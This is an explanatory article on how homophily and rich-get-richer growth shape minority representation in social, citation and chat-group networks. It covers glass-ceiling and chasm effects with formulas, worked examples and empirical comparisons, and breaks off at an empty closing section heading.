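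If the groups are equally large, the traffic balances by symmetry for any value of ρ. Both exponents are then 3, so homophily alone does not disadvantage either group.

The effect of removing rich-get-richer growth is less clear-cut. Avin and colleagues proved that there is no strong glass ceiling if newcomers pick existing nodes with equal chance and then accept or reject them by color as before. Very popular nodes are then so rare that the average squared degree is finite for both groups. Zhang and colleagues go further and take earlier work to imply that homophily with equal-chance choice cannot produce glass-ceiling effects.

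The minority's share can still fall. With r = 0.3 and ρ = 0.7, each increase of one in the minimum number of links leaves 47.9 percent of the remaining red nodes and 50.9 percent of the remaining blue nodes. By this calculation, red nodes make up 20 percent of those with at least 10 links and 12 percent of those with at least 20, and their share continues towards zero. This meets the definition of a tail glass ceiling. It is consistent with the theorem because, as Avin and colleagues point out, neither kind of glass ceiling implies the other.

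Homophily is enough to put a minority at a disadvantage, but the rich-get-richer rule greatly increases how much the minority can lose. With equal-chance choice, only about two nodes in a million have 20 links or more, whereas under the rich-get-richer rule about two in a million have 1,000 or more. Rich-get-richer growth also widens the gap in average degree between the groups from about 6 percent to 11 percent.

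### Supervisors in computer science

Avin and colleagues compared the model with a network of mentors and students in computer science, which they built from DBLP, a database of most publications in the field. The network covers more than 30 years and has 434,232 researchers and 389,296 links. In the slides *Homophily and the Emergence of a Glass Ceiling Effect in Social Networks*, Avin, Keller and colleagues say they assigned gender by first name if the name was at least 90 percent likely to belong to one gender. They considered someone a possible mentor only if that person's first article appeared more than four years before the student's. The links are therefore inferred from publication records, and some may not reflect actual supervision.

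Women made up 21 percent of the researchers and had an average of 1.48 links, compared with 1.87 for men. Among researchers with a degree of at least 2, fewer than 15 percent were women, and the share kept falling at higher degrees. A few women had very high degrees, but the numbers there were too small to show a trend. The power-law exponent was 2.91 for women and 2.58 for men. With these exponents, the ratio of women to men would fall by more than half with every tenfold rise in degree.

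There was also some homophily. Given the numbers of women and men, chance would produce about 128,000 links between women and men, but there were 101,607. Allowing for the women's lower average degree, chance would produce about 110,800, and the actual number was about 8 percent below that. The difference in degree accounted for most of the apparent homophily.

The data agree with the model in direction, but less well in detail. The share of women dropped most at the first step, between all researchers and those with at least two links. A researcher's degree is the number of students plus one, so this step separates researchers who have supervised a student from those who have not. The model cannot produce such a large drop. If 21 percent of newcomers are red, even the value of ρ that lowers the red share most brings it down only to about 18 percent among nodes with at least two links. The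 men's exponent is also too low for the model, whose blue exponent cannot fall below about 2.91 for a minority of this size.

Something else must therefore have contributed. Women may have left research before they could supervise anyone. The share of women in the network also rose over the decades, whereas the model assumes a constant share of women among newcomers. Women were therefore more recent arrivals on average and had had less time to find students, which could make them scarce among the most established supervisors even without homophily.

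The exponents are based on a narrow range of student counts. Few researchers had more than 50 students, so the counts mostly span less than the two or three factors of ten that Perc recommends for a power law.

### Links, exits and quality

Some of the model's simplifications matter little. In the original version, each newcomer makes a single link, which suits doctoral students better than users of a social network. In *Power-law hypothesis and (un)fairness of PageRank on undirected multi-type PAMs*, Borgs, Henning and colleagues (2026) study a more general version with any number of groups and any fixed number of links per newcomer. Drawing on earlier theorems, they give the exact long-run distribution of degrees in each group. If newcomers of both colors make the same number of links, that number does not affect the exponents.

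The number of links each newcomer makes affects the degree at which the decline in the red share starts. When each newcomer makes five links, every node starts with five, so the decline starts there. For r = 0.3 and ρ = 0.7, the formula gives a red share of 18 percent among nodes with at least 100 links and 11 percent among those with at least 1,000. With one link per newcomer, the figures are 15 and 9 percent.

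The model also makes the simplifying assumptions that links have no direction and that only newcomers create them. On many websites, attention can flow one way, and established users keep following new accounts. *A Directed, Bi-Populated Preferential Attachment Model* (Nettasinghe, Alipourfard and colleagues, 2021) extends the model to directed links. *Emergence of Structural Disparities in the Web of Scientific Citations* (Nettasinghe, Alipourfard and colleagues, 2026) uses a model with three kinds of event: a newcomer cites an established author, an established author cites a newcomer, or one established author cites another. In each case, authors' preferences for well-connected authors and for their own group affect who cites whom.

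One measure of a group's power in a directed network is the recognition it receives divided by the recognition it gives. Suppose women give 30 percent of all citations but receive 25 percent. Their power is 25/30, or 0.83, and men's is 75/70, or 1.07, so women have 0.78 times the power of men. A small group does not score lower simply because it is small, since it also gives fewer citations.

In all six scientific fields that Nettasinghe and colleagues examined, women had less power than men by this measure. The gap was largest in political science and economics, where women made up 34 and 28 percent of authors, and smallest in psychology, where the balance was most even. This pattern fits the idea that a smaller minority does worse, but six fields are too few to rule out that other differences between them explain it.

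Authors at the 100 top-ranked institutions were also a minority, but they had far more power than everyone else. In the model of Avin and colleagues, a minority can at best match the majority, because both groups are equally homophilic. Prestige can break this symmetry if outsiders are keen to cite elite authors while elite authors mostly cite each other. A minority is therefore at a disadvantage only under certain patterns of preference.

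The model also leaves out people who quit. Women leave many professions at higher rates than men, a pattern often called the leaky pipeline. Avin and colleagues note that whether adding departures to a model produces a glass ceiling depends on the details. The glass ceiling may also cause departures, since people who see little chance of reaching the top have less reason to stay. A later model, in *Modeling and analysis of glass ceiling and power inequality in bi-populated societies* (2017), includes the leaky pipeline alongside group size and homophily.

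All nodes in the model are equally good, so it shows that a large gap at the top can arise without any difference in quality. This assumption also means that the model cannot be used to estimate how much of a real gap comes from homophily and rich-get-richer growth. Family responsibilities, discrimination, differences in what people choose to work on, and algorithms that recommend links can also lead to lower degrees for one group. Avin and colleagues present the two forces as a partial explanation and think a fuller model would probably combine several mechanisms.

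## When does the disadvantage shrink or reverse?

A minority can be over-represented at the top if people prefer to link to the other group, or if the minority favors its own members much more strongly than the majority does. *Homophily influences ranking of minorities in social networks* (Karimi, Génois and colleagues, 2018) shows when this happens, using a model close to Avin and colleagues'.

As in the measure of homophily described earlier, a newcomer gives members of its own group the weight h and members of the other group the weight 1 − h. Here, its chance of linking to a node is proportional to this weight multiplied by the node's degree. Newcomers link only to their own group at h = 1, have no preference at h = 0.5, and link only to the other group at h = 0. Values below 0.5 represent a preference for the other group, called heterophily.

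If both groups have the same h, a member of the other group counts (1 − h)/h times as much as an equally well-connected member of one's own group. This ratio is the acceptance probability ρ from the previous section, so ρ = 0.7 corresponds to h = 0.59. When h is below 0.5, ρ is above 1 and cannot be a probability, but the equations still hold.

### From heterophily to segregation

For a minority of 20 percent, the equations give these long-run results:

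| h | ρ | Minority's share of link ends | Minority's exponent | Majority's exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50% | 2.25 | 6.00 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 41% | 2.32 | 4.09 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20% | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 16% | 3.63 | 2.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 16% | 3.61 | 2.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 17% | 3.34 | 2.94 |
| 1 | 0 | 20% | 3.00 | 3.00 |

At h = 0, every link connects a minority member to a majority member, so each group holds half of the link ends, and the average minority member has four times as many links as the average majority member. The minority also has the smaller exponent, so it dominates the top ranks by number of links. Its advantage disappears at h = 0.5 and becomes a disadvantage above that.

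Karimi and colleagues place the minority's low point near h = 0.8, although for a 20 percent minority the results are almost the same between 0.7 and 0.8. Above 0.8, minority newcomers increasingly choose other minority members, and the minority recovers. The majority's exponent barely changes between h = 0.5 and h = 1, because its members compete mostly among themselves.

A minority that recovers through segregation can have as many links per person as the majority and still miss most of the information that spreads through the network. Karimi and colleagues also simulated this spread in networks of 2,000 nodes, where each contact passed information on with probability 0.2. From about h = 0.9, information took much longer to get from one group to the other, and at h = 1 it never did.

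### Four real networks

Karimi and colleagues compared the model with four networks, estimating a separate h for each group.

| Network | Nodes | Minority | h of minority | h of majority | Minority among the best connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual contacts, Brazil | 16,730 | Sex workers, 40% | 0 | 0 | Over-represented |
| Online dating site | 29,341 | Smaller group, 44% | 0.20 | 0.17 | Over-represented |
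| Co-authors in computer science | 280,200 | Women, 22% | 0.57 | 0.56 | Slightly under-represented |
| Citations between physics papers | 1,853 | Classical statistical mechanics, 37% | 0.8 | 1.0 | Strongly under-represented |

They estimated h from the number of links within each group, then simulated networks with the same values. Most of the minority's actual shares at the top fell within the normal variation of the simulations. This is a fair test because they didn't use the rankings to estimate h, but four networks are a small sample. The Brazilian result can also be explained without rich-get-richer growth, because if every link joins a sex worker and a client, the smaller group must have the higher average number of links.

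### When one group is more homophilic

In the physics papers, the two groups were not equally homophilic, and this deepened the minority's disadvantage. Unequal homophily can also reverse the disadvantage.

Suppose that 100 newcomers each form one link, 20 of them belong to the minority, and the minority currently holds 20 percent of link ends. Minority newcomers have h = 0.8, so they choose a minority node with probability (0.8 × 0.2)/(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8), or one half, which gives the minority 10 links. If the 80 majority newcomers have no preference, a fifth of them choose minority nodes, which adds 16 links and brings the minority's total to 26 out of 100. If the majority had h = 0.8 as well, only about 5 of its newcomers would choose minority nodes, and the minority would get about 15 links.

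When the majority has no preference between groups, the minority's share of link ends eventually settles at about 27 percent. The minority's degree distribution has an exponent of 2.61, compared with 3.19 for the majority, which means a larger fraction of minority nodes become very highly linked. If each newcomer makes one link, the minority makes up 38 percent of nodes with at least 10 links and 69 percent of those with at least 100. The majority now faces the glass ceiling. Women on Instagram may be in a similar position, since they outnumber men but are scarcer among the most popular users.

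The break-even point follows from the same equations. Let w = h/(1 − h), which is how many times more a member of one's own group counts than an equally well-connected outsider. If the minority's share of the population is f, neither group has an advantage when

f × (w of minority − 1) = (1 − f) × (w of majority − 1).

The minority gains if the left side is larger. A minority of 20 percent needs more than four times as much extra preference for its own members as the majority has. At h = 0.8, minority members count each other four times as much as outsiders, an excess of 3. The majority's excess must stay below 0.75, so its h must be below 0.64. The formula gives the right direction for all four networks in the table.

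### Links that go one way

On sites where people follow accounts, a person may have many followers simply because they follow many people who follow back. Nettasinghe and colleagues account for this in their directed model. For each group, they divide the number of members with at least k followers by the number who follow at least k others. A group faces a glass ceiling if its ratio divided by the other group's tends to zero as k rises. This ceiling differs from the one Avin and colleagues defined, and it cannot occur in an undirected network, where each group's ratio is always 1.

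The model adds one link at a time, through the three kinds of event described in the previous section. An established account's chance of being considered as someone to follow is proportional to its follower count plus a constant, δ. A larger δ weakens rich-get-richer growth. The follower's preference, which works like h, then determines whether the link forms.

Each group ends up with one exponent for followers and another for accounts followed. The group facing the ceiling is the one for which the first exponent minus the second is larger. The simplest cases are these:

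| Who follows whom | Result |
|---|---|
| Neither group has a preference | Equal exponents and no ceiling, whatever the group sizes |
| Each group follows only itself* | Equal exponents and no ceiling |
| Each group follows only the other* | The smaller group has more highly followed members for its size |
| Both groups follow only the first group | The second group has no followers and faces a ceiling, even if it is the majority |

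*These cases assume that established members do not follow each other.

The definition can give an odd result in the third case. Suppose the minority is 20 percent of the population, a newcomer is the one who follows in 80 percent of events, and δ = 1. The follower exponent is then about 2.4 for the minority and 8 for the majority, so nearly all highly followed accounts belong to the minority. But hardly anyone in the majority follows many accounts, so the majority's ratio is enormous and the minority faces a ceiling by the definition. The follower exponents alone are a better guide to visibility.

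### Gender and prestige in citations

In *Emergence of Structural Inequalities in Scientific Citation Networks*, Nettasinghe, Alipourfard and colleagues (2021) tested the directed model on author citation networks in six fields, ranging from 111,000 people in management to 7.6 million in computer science. They inferred gender from first names and compared men and women as groups by their power, the ratio of citations received to citations given.

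| Field | Women | h of women | h of men | Women's power relative to men's | Same ratio in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political science | 34% | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Economics | 28% | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Management | 35% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Physics | 16% | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Computer science | 26% | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Psychology | 50% | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

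Group size does not explain why the gap between men and women is wider in some fields than in others. Physics has the smallest share of women, but three other fields have wider gaps. The gap is narrowest in psychology and computer science, where men and women have similar levels of homophily (h).

Authors at the 100 top-ranked institutions have more power than other authors, although they are a smaller minority than women in every field except physics.

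| Field | Elite authors | h of elite | h of others | Elite's power relative to others' | Same ratio in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 12% | 0.83 | 0.29 | 3.11 | 3.53 |
| Economics | 13% | 0.81 | 0.30 | 2.31 | 3.89 |
| Computer science | 9% | 0.85 | 0.31 | 1.91 | 4.54 |
| Political science | 17% | 0.72 | 0.44 | 1.86 | 3.32 |
| Physics | 22% | 0.72 | 0.44 | 1.52 | 1.94 |
| Psychology | 23% | 0.74 | 0.47 | 1.11 | 1.79 |

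Elite authors prefer to cite each other, and outsiders prefer to cite them too. In management, economics and computer science, the elite's relative power almost doubled when Nettasinghe and colleagues narrowed the definition of elite from the top 100 institutions to the top 10. They compare this to an exclusive club, which becomes more powerful as it gets smaller because outsiders still want to associate with its members.

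The model's close match for gender is only limited evidence for the model, because the researchers chose δ to bring its power ratio as close as possible to the measured one and estimated h from the same citations. Even with this fitting, the model greatly overstates the power of elite authors in most fields. Data on affiliations were also patchy, and the paper describes authors without an affiliation as excluded in one place and counted as non-elite in another. The model has no measure of quality, so a high h for elite authors may partly reflect better-funded or more useful work.

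The 2026 paper by Nettasinghe and colleagues reports the same gender figures, so it does not independently confirm them. It also reports that gender and institutional prestige are almost uncorrelated, so the gender gap is unlikely to be just a result of differences in prestige.

### Friends of friends

None of these models includes triadic closure, in which a person links to a friend of a friend and so completes a triangle. Many researchers have assumed that triadic closure increases segregation, because people whose friends are mostly like themselves will meet more people like themselves through those friends.

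Abebe, Immorlica and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation*, argue that triadic closure, in which people link to friends of their friends, usually reduces segregation. Suppose there are two equally large groups and 75 percent of everyone's links stay within their own group. A friend of a friend belongs to a person's own group if both links stay within a group or both cross between groups, which has a probability of 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5 percent. The other 37.5 percent of friends of friends belong to the other group, compared with only 25 percent of direct friends, so linking to a random friend of a friend makes the network more mixed.

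Triadic closure mixes the network, but a link to a random stranger would mix it even more, because half of all strangers belong to the other group. Whether triadic closure reduces segregation depends on which kind of link it replaces. Abebe and colleagues proved both results for large networks in which the chance of a link depends only on the two people's groups. They also proved that, under homophily, closing a random triangle raises the minority's average centrality relative to the majority's, on a measure that gives more weight to links with well-connected people.

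In a growing network, triadic closure can reduce segregation even when the total number of links stays the same. Suppose each newcomer makes eight links, six to their own group and two to the other, so that a quarter of links are mixed. If newcomers instead choose three friends from their own group and one from the other, then find four more through these friends in the same proportions, the mixed share rises to a third.

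Asikainen and colleagues found that triadic closure strengthens homophily. Abebe and colleagues traced their different result to the earlier model's assumption that people favor their own group again when choosing among friends of friends. When Abebe and colleagues removed this second preference, triadic closure reduced segregation.

In *Network inequality through preferential attachment, triadic closure, and homophily*, Bachmann, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2026) tested both assumptions in a model called PATCH. The model has 5,000 nodes, a fifth of them in the minority, and each node makes three links when it arrives. The first link can go to any node. Each later link goes to a friend of a friend with a fixed probability, and otherwise can go to any node. Nodes choose among friends of friends either at random or by the same preferences they use for other links.

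With random choice, triadic closure reduced segregation, as Abebe and colleagues had found. With homophilic choice, it had no effect on segregation, so PATCH did not reproduce the increase that Asikainen and colleagues had reported. But links in PATCH are permanent, whereas people in Asikainen and colleagues' model dropped an old link whenever they made a new one. Triadic closure may therefore still increase segregation in networks where people often cut ties.

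Triadic closure, in which people connect with friends of friends, narrowed the gap in number of connections between the groups when people chose among those friends of friends at random. In most settings, though, it increased inequality across the whole population, because well-connected people are more likely to be friends of friends. The group that was ahead was also more unequal internally, so the advantage went mainly to a few of its members.

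Homophily was the main cause of the gap between groups, and preferential attachment was the main cause of inequality overall. Espín-Noboa and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated directed networks. The PATCH paper's results section reports that preferential attachment narrows the gap between groups, but its discussion section reports the opposite. The paper measures this gap as the chance that a random minority member has more links than a random majority member. Because most people have few links, this measure reveals little about the people with the most links.

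Bachmann and colleagues also fitted PATCH to co-authorship in physics and computer science and to citations in physics, for each decade from the 1970s on. The best-fitting model always included mild gender homophily and preferential attachment in both kinds of choice. This suggests that scientists do not choose randomly among friends of friends, so the reduction in segregation that Abebe and colleagues describe may be weak in these networks.

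### Why estimates of homophily can mislead

All these results depend on measuring homophily correctly, and the simplest measures can mislead when the groups differ in size. Bachmann and colleagues use the EI index, which subtracts the share of links within groups from the share between them. It runs from −1 for complete segregation to 1 when every link crosses groups. If people ignore group membership when they form links, the index is expected to be zero only when the groups are the same size. With a minority of 20 percent, chance alone makes 32 percent of links mixed and 68 percent internal, so the index is −0.36. With a minority of 10 percent, it is −0.64. If women's share of a field rises from 10 to 20 percent, the index therefore rises even if nobody's preferences change. In the scientific networks, most of the index's increase over the decades matched what the growing share of women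 would produce.

A single measure of homophily for the whole network can also miss opposite preferences in the two groups. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a 20 percent minority that strongly prefers to link to the majority (h = 0.1) and a majority that prefers to link to itself (h = 0.7). Assortativity, a common measure that compares the number of links within groups with the number expected by chance, is then close to zero, as if nobody had a preference. Counting the links within each group separately avoids this problem.

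Measuring preferences against head counts is also misleading when one group is less active or less visible, and the 2021 citation study may contain an example. In management, the fitted δ is so large that the model measures preferences almost entirely against head counts. Women are 35 percent of authors, and the fitted values imply that about 31 percent of women's citations go to women, compared with about 26 percent of men's. Women therefore appear heterophilic, with an h of 0.46, although they cite women more often than men do. The low h may reflect women's lower visibility in the field as much as any preference for citing men.

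Triadic closure can also be mistaken for homophily. If a few women in a department work together and then introduce their co-authors to one another, the resulting cluster can look like a strong preference for working with women. *Disentangling Homophily, Community Structure, and Triadic Closure in Networks* (Peixoto, 2022) reports that the two processes leave traces that are hard to tell apart, and offers a statistical method for separating them using a single snapshot of a network.

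## Why can the bias point one way at the top and another way lower down?

A minority's share can rise with popularity among small and medium-sized groups, then fall among the largest, so whether growth seems to favor the minority depends on which groups are compared. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in chat groups and called it the chasm effect. They attribute it to people finding groups in two ways, one of which is more affected by homophily than the other.

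The growth model of Avin and colleagues cannot produce a bias that changes direction, because the minority's share falls at every step from the least connected nodes to the best connected.

### The evidence from chat groups

The larger of the two datasets comes from QQ. *Empirical Studies on the Network of Social Groups* (You, Han and colleagues, 2015) analyzed more than 58.5 million QQ groups founded between 2005 and 2011, and 274 million users. Zhang and colleagues later used the same data and called a group female-dominated if women made up more than 42.5 percent of its members, the same as women's share of all users.

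The other dataset covers political WhatsApp groups in India around the 2019 national election. Garimella and Eckles (2020) collected it from public groups and describe their method in *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups*. Zhang and colleagues classified 1,198 groups as supporting the ruling BJP and 465 as opposing it.

| | QQ | WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|
| Minority | Women | Opponents of the BJP |
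| Minority's share of users | 42.5% | 25.6% |
| Minority's share of groups | 41.0% | 28.0% |
| Group sizes analyzed | 1 to 100 | 52 to 165 |
| Share of minority-dominated groups rises up to | 55 members | 85 members |
| Average share of minority members rises up to | 55 members | 82 members |

Beyond these sizes, the minority's share falls in both datasets.

QQ limits groups to 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 members, depending on the founder's account, and the number of groups drops abruptly at each limit. Zhang and colleagues avoided these drops by leaving out groups with more than 100 members. Only 0.8 percent of groups are that large, but they are the most visible. The QQ data therefore show a decline between 55 and 100 members, not at the very top.

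In tiny groups, the label "female-dominated" depends heavily on the exact number of members. One woman is enough to put a pair above the 42.5 percent mark, but a group of three needs two. If people joined groups without regard to gender, 42.5 percent of groups with one member would be female-dominated, compared with 66.9 percent of those with two, 38.8 percent of those with three and 56.8 percent of those with four. The average share of women is a better measure because it has no such threshold, and it changes direction at the same group size.

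The turn may also reflect a change in the kind of group. You et al. found that the number of QQ groups declines slowly with size up to about 50 members and faster after that, which is close to the size at which the share of women peaks. Some QQ groups consist of people with a common interest, while others belong to a university or a company. If these kinds differ in both size and gender balance, the share of women could rise and fall with group size even without homophily.

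Zhang and colleagues report that 40.9 percent of QQ groups have fewer than 55 members. The true figure is probably higher, because if the number of groups declines with size, more than half of all groups with up to 100 members must have fewer than 55. The lower range is therefore more important, since it contains most groups.

The WhatsApp evidence is weaker. WhatsApp has no directory of groups, so Garimella and Eckles searched Facebook, Twitter and Google for invitation links and could not estimate how representative their sample was. Groups supporting the BJP, including unofficial religious ones, made up 24.4 percent of the sample, and groups of Congress, the main opposition party, made up 5 percent. Garimella and Eckles suggest that Congress may have lacked a coordinated WhatsApp strategy. Group sizes may also depend on how each party campaigned.

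Zhang and colleagues also left out all WhatsApp groups with fewer than 52 members for privacy reasons. The remaining group sizes, from 52 to 165 members, have fewer than 15 groups each on average, about four of them opposed to the BJP. With so few groups, chance alone would typically shift the minority's share at any one size by about 12 percentage points. Combining neighboring sizes reduces this noise but makes it harder to locate any turn in the bias.

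The two WhatsApp measures are not independent either. Zhang and colleagues labeled users by the groups they had joined, so a person in only one group gets that group's leaning. A user counts as a BJP supporter only if more than 72 percent of their groups support the party, so someone in two supporting groups and one opposing group counts as an opponent. This method also builds some homophily into the data, because two people who share their only group always get the same label.

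### Direction and level

Formally, there is a chasm effect if the minority's share of groups rises with size up to some point and then falls. The definition depends on the direction of this trend, not on whether the minority is over- or under-represented at a given size.

Suppose a minority has 30 percent of all groups. It might have 20 percent of the smallest groups, 36 percent of the medium-sized ones and 15 percent of the largest. Or those shares might be 32, 36 and 15 percent. Both cases meet the definition, but the minority is underrepresented among the smallest groups only in the first case.

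A minority cannot be under-represented in groups of every size, because its shares at the different sizes must average out to its overall share. If it is under-represented in both the smallest and the largest groups, it must be over-represented somewhere in between. For example, an employer who advertises only in groups above a certain size could reach too few or too many women, depending on the cut-off.

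### Two ways of finding a group

Zhang and colleagues explain the chasm with a model in which both people and chat groups have a color, red for the minority and blue for the majority. Each step adds one membership:

1. One person acts. With a fixed probability this is a newcomer, who is red with probability r. Otherwise it is an existing member, and people who already belong to many groups are proportionally more likely to act.
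2. With probability η (eta), the person founds a new group, which takes the founder's color.
3. Otherwise the person looks for an existing group. With probability ξ (xi), they use the popularity channel and find a group with probability proportional to its size. With probability 1 − ξ, they use the equal-chance channel, where every group is equally likely.
4. If the group has the person's own color, they join it. If not, they join with an acceptance probability ρ, which may differ between the channels. If they decline, they return to step 3.

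The popularity channel might represent hearing about a group from one of its many members, and the equal-chance channel might represent a topic search that ignores group size. Zhang and colleagues call homophily selective when it acts on only one channel.

In the model, red and blue people act equally often, so the number of groups per person follows the same power law for both. The QQ data match this, with an exponent of 3.82 for both women and men. On WhatsApp the exponents are close, at 2.29 for opponents of the BJP and 2.23 for supporters. Differences in how many groups people join therefore do not seem to explain why the groups differ in size.

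After t steps, a group with k members gains another in the next step with probability

(C1 × k + C2)/t.

C1 is the growth constant for the popularity channel, and C2 is the constant for the equal-chance channel. Small groups grow mostly through the equal-chance channel because C1 × k is small, while large groups grow mostly through the popularity channel. If homophily acts on only one channel, it therefore affects small and large groups differently.

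### Four combinations

Zhang and colleagues compare four versions of this model. The table gives their conclusions and the red share of groups for r = 0.3, η = 0.05 and an acceptance probability of 0.1 wherever homophily acts. The two channels are equally likely, except in the last row. The percentages come from the model's formulas, not from observed data.

| Where homophily acts | Glass ceiling | Chasm | 1 member | 12 members | 100 members |
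|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity channel only | Yes | Yes | 30.2% | 31.3% | 21.2% |
| Equal-chance channel only | No | No | 38.9% | 27.2% | 18.8% |
| Both channels | Yes | No | 31.7% | 30.2% | 25.3% |
| Popularity channel, with no equal-chance channel | Yes | No | 30.1% | 29.7% | 29.2% |

In the first version, red groups never grow faster than blue groups of the same size. Their share rises in the lower range because they grow more slowly, so more of them stay at moderate sizes while blue groups grow larger. Since red groups make up 30 percent of all groups but few of the largest, they must make up more than 30 percent of the smaller ones.

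Where this surplus appears depends on how the difference in growth varies with group size. When homophily acts only on the popularity channel, a blue group with one member grows 1 percent faster than a red group of the same size. The difference is 12 percent for groups with 12 members and 39 percent for groups with 100. The smallest groups are hardly affected, so the surplus of red groups peaks at a moderate size.

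When homophily acts equally on both channels, blue groups have the same proportional advantage at every size. Red groups therefore fall behind from the start, so their share is highest among groups with one member and only falls as group size increases. The same happens without an equal-chance channel. In this example, the red share then falls slowly because the two colors have very similar growth constants.

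If homophily acts only on the equal-chance channel, C1 is the same for both colors but C2 is larger for blue groups. The blue groups' advantage is greatest when they are small and becomes negligible as they grow. As group size increases, the red share falls quickly at first and then levels off at about 17 percent. Because it does not approach zero, there is no glass ceiling in the strict sense. But at 100 members the red share is lower than in the other three versions, so a minority can do badly even where the theorem rules out a glass ceiling.

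Zhang and colleagues conclude that the simple model needs two features to produce both a chasm and a glass ceiling. The first, an equal-chance channel, lets small groups of both colors grow. The second, homophily that acts only on the popularity channel, holds red groups back once they are larger.

### The turning point

The size at which the red share peaks follows from counting groups at each size, as Avin and colleagues counted nodes at each degree. Let G(k) be the long-run number of groups of one color with k members, per step, and let n be the rate at which new groups of that color appear, which is rη for red and (1 − r)η for blue. Then

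G(1) = n/(1 + C1 + C2) and

G(k) = G(k − 1) × ((k − 1)C1 + C2)/(1 + kC1 + C2).

For large k, C2 hardly matters, so the exponent is again 1 + 1/C1. Red groups therefore face a glass ceiling if their C1 is smaller than that of blue groups.

From one size to the next, the number of groups falls by the fraction (1 + C1)/(1 + kC1 + C2). The red share rises as long as this fraction is smaller for red groups than for blue. The two fractions are equal at

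k* = [(1 + C1(B))(1 + C2(R)) − (1 + C1(R))(1 + C2(B))]/(C1(B) − C1(R)).

Zhang and colleagues proved that, when C1 is smaller for red groups, a chasm occurs exactly when k* is above 2. In that case, the red share rises up to the largest whole number below k* and falls after that. If k* is below 2, the share falls from the first step.

When homophily acts only on the popularity channel, everyone accepts whatever the equal-chance channel offers. C2 is then the same for both colors, and the formula becomes

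k* = (1 + C2)(C1(B) − C1(R))/(C1(B) − C1(R)) = 1 + C2.

In this case, C2 is the average number of members a group gains through the equal-chance channel. The red share therefore peaks in groups of about C2 + 1 members, counting the founder. More use of the equal-chance channel moves the peak to larger groups. A lower rate of new groups does too, because each group then gets more of the joiners.

The formula also gives the other results in the table. With equal homophily on both channels, k* is 1 − (1 − ξ)/(ηξ), which is below 1. Without an equal-chance channel, C2 is zero and k* equals 1.

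### A worked example

In the first row of the table, r = 0.3, η = 0.05 and ξ = 0.5. People accept groups of the other color with probability ρ = 0.1 on the popularity channel and always accept them on the equal-chance channel.

Let α* be the long-run share of all memberships that belong to red groups. An attempt to join fails only if the popularity channel leads to a group of the other color and the person declines. A red person's attempt therefore succeeds with probability s(R) = 1 − (1 − ρ)ξ(1 − α*), and a blue person's with probability s(B) = 1 − (1 − ρ)ξα*. The growth constants are

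C1(R) = (1 − η)ξ × [r/s(R) + (1 − r)ρ/s(B)],

C1(B) = (1 − η)ξ × [(1 − r)/s(B) + rρ/s(R)] and

C2 = ((1 − η)(1 − ξ)/η) × [r/s(R) + (1 − r)/s(B)].

Red groups gain memberships from their founders, through the popularity channel and through the equal-chance channel, so α* satisfies

α* = rη + C1(R)α* + C2rη.

The solution is α* ≈ 0.257. This gives s(R) ≈ 0.665 and s(B) ≈ 0.885, and the growth constants are C1(R) ≈ 0.252, C1(B) ≈ 0.397 and C2 ≈ 11.8. The turning point is k* ≈ 12.8, so the red share peaks at 12 members. The average group has 20 members, made up of its founder, 11.8 people who joined through the equal-chance channel and 7.2 who joined through the popularity channel.

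| Members | Red share at exactly this size | Red share at this size or larger | Groups per million at this size or larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.2% | 30.0% | 1,000,000 |
| 12 | 31.3% | 29.1% | about 464,000 |
| 100 | 21.2% | 16.3% | about 23,300 |
| 1,000 | 2.3% | 1.5% | about 110 |

The red share rises by only about 1 percentage point between 1 and 12 members, then falls 10 points by 100 members. A researcher would need roughly 30,000 groups with 1 member and another 30,000 with 12 to detect the rise reliably. A dataset as large as QQ's has that many, but the WhatsApp sample does not.

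The rise also disappears if the groups are counted from the top down. The red share among groups with *at least* a given number of members falls from the start as that minimum increases, because each increase removes small groups in which red is slightly over-represented. Studies that report only a minority's share of the top 1 percent, the top 10 percent and so on can therefore miss a chasm.

In this example, red groups make up slightly more than 30 percent of groups with one member. This always happens when homophily acts only on the popularity channel, because red groups grow past one member a little more slowly than blue ones. The simple model can therefore explain a rising share in the lower range, but not the scarcity that Zhang and colleagues report among the smallest groups in their data.

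### When the two sides have different preferences

To reproduce real networks, Zhang and colleagues gave each color its own acceptance probability on each channel. This more general model can make a minority scarce at both ends.

Suppose everything in the worked example stays the same, except that red people now turn down half of the blue groups they find through the equal-chance channel. Blue people still accept every group they find that way. C2 becomes about 13.3 for red groups and 10.5 for blue groups, and k* rises from 12.8 to about 51. By this calculation, the red share is 26 percent among groups with one member, 34 percent among those with 50 and 14 percent among those with 1,000.

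Red groups now grow faster than blue groups of the same size up to about 28 members, and more slowly after that. The faster growth of small red groups is part of why the share rises here. In the simple model, the share rises even though red groups grow more slowly at every size, so the same curve can have different causes.

The chosen values are illustrative, not estimates for QQ. The simple version of the model is unlikely to fit QQ because its turning point cannot exceed the average group size, 1/η. The share of women peaks at 55 members, and the average must be below that if the number of QQ groups declines with size as You and colleagues describe. A modest difference in preferences is enough to move the turning point to 55.

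The bias does not always change direction. Zhang and colleagues point out that under some conditions their general model puts the minority at a growing disadvantage from the smallest groups to the largest. The direction may also stay the same in networks where people strongly prefer the other group. *Simulating systematic bias in attributed social networks and its effect on rankings* (2020) reports that the minority's over-representation in such networks hardly depends on how many top nodes are counted.

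Networks without rich-get-richer growth can also lack a chasm. *Minority Representation in Network Rankings* (Shen, MacDonald and Kolaczyk, 2025) studies a model in which every pair of nodes links with a fixed probability that depends only on their groups. When people are slightly more likely to link within their own group, the degrees in each group follow bell curves of the same width around different averages. As degree increases, the ratio between two such curves either only rises or only falls, so the minority's share cannot rise and then fall.

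### How well does the model fit?

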